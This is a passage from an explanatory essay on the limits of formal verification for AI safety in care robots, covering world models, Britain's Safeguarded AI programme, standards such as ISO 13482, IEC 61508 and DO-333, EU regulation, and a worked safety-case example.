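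In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 LessWrong essay, Andrew Dickson argues that formal verification won't work for the threats people worry about most. For example, nobody can model the human body well enough to prove that a given DNA sequence is harmless, and even a good model would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can take. He thinks strong proofs are possible for software and very simple physical systems, but not for the complicated world in which AI does harm.

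One reply is that the world model can be cautious instead of accurate. If nobody knows whether the man will try to stand, the model can include both possibilities. The proof then doesn't depend on a guess about what he will do, but each extra possibility rules out more actions. If the model assumed that the man might do anything at any moment, the robot couldn't come within arm's reach of him, so it couldn't help him up. The six-litre water tank for which no shield exists has the same problem.

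Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Robotics research from 2025 and 2026 supplies some of the components on a small scale. The easy-to-use shielding tool generates a world model and RoboGuard generates a safety specification, but neither includes a mathematical model of how people in a household behave.

Language models have also become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This mainly helps the verifier, which was already the strongest of the three components for robots. It helps less with finding out whether a world model is true, and hardly at all with deciding what should count as harm.

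### What regulators accept for a care robot

Charisi and colleagues compare certifying a machine with licensing a person. Surgeons, for example, qualify by passing examinations, without any formal proof that they are competent. The paper treats aircraft autopilots as the gold standard for safety in autonomous systems, based on accidents per mile flown. Charisi and colleagues doubt that accidents per mile is always the best measure, because an accident in the air is usually much worse than one on the road.

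Current standards for care robots are mostly about physical safety. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, covers hazards such as collisions, instability and batteries. The manufacturer assesses and reduces the risks, then demonstrates the result by methods such as inspection, practical tests, measurement and software examination. A proof could count as part of the software examination, but the standard doesn't require one.

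Other standards make more use of proof. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends formal methods for software, most strongly at the highest of its four safety levels. In aviation, the 2011 supplement DO-333 sets out how developers can replace some tests with proofs. A proof about the unmanned aircraft's decisions would therefore fit an existing procedure better than a proof about a robot that reminds people to take their tablets.

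Ethical requirements are less developed. Charisi and colleagues report that the 2016 edition of BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, identifies the issues designers should consider but doesn't specify the requirements. A model checker therefore has no official property to check. Charisi and colleagues suggest that the requirements could be expressed as formal rules, example scenarios, or a statistical standard that the system must meet over a large set of test cases.

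The European Union's AI Act leans towards statistical evidence, requiring systems it classes as high-risk to be tested against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the developer has set beforehand. Whether a care robot falls into this class depends on what it does and which product laws apply to it. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess machines that use self-evolving machine learning for a safety function. Fixed, hand-written rules don't trigger this requirement, so using explicit norms may spare a manufacturer the outside assessment, whether or not anyone has proved anything about those norms.

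A manufacturer can combine the different kinds of evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose tests show that the companion robot's camera misses one fall in 50, and that one call in 200 doesn't get through to a nurse. If a proof rules out mistakes in the instructions, about 2.5% of falls will go unanswered. If the instructions were in the wrong order, and so failed in one fall out of 100, the figure would be about 3.5%. The proof removes the fault that testers are most likely to miss, but the manufacturer would have to buy a better camera to reduce the figure much further.
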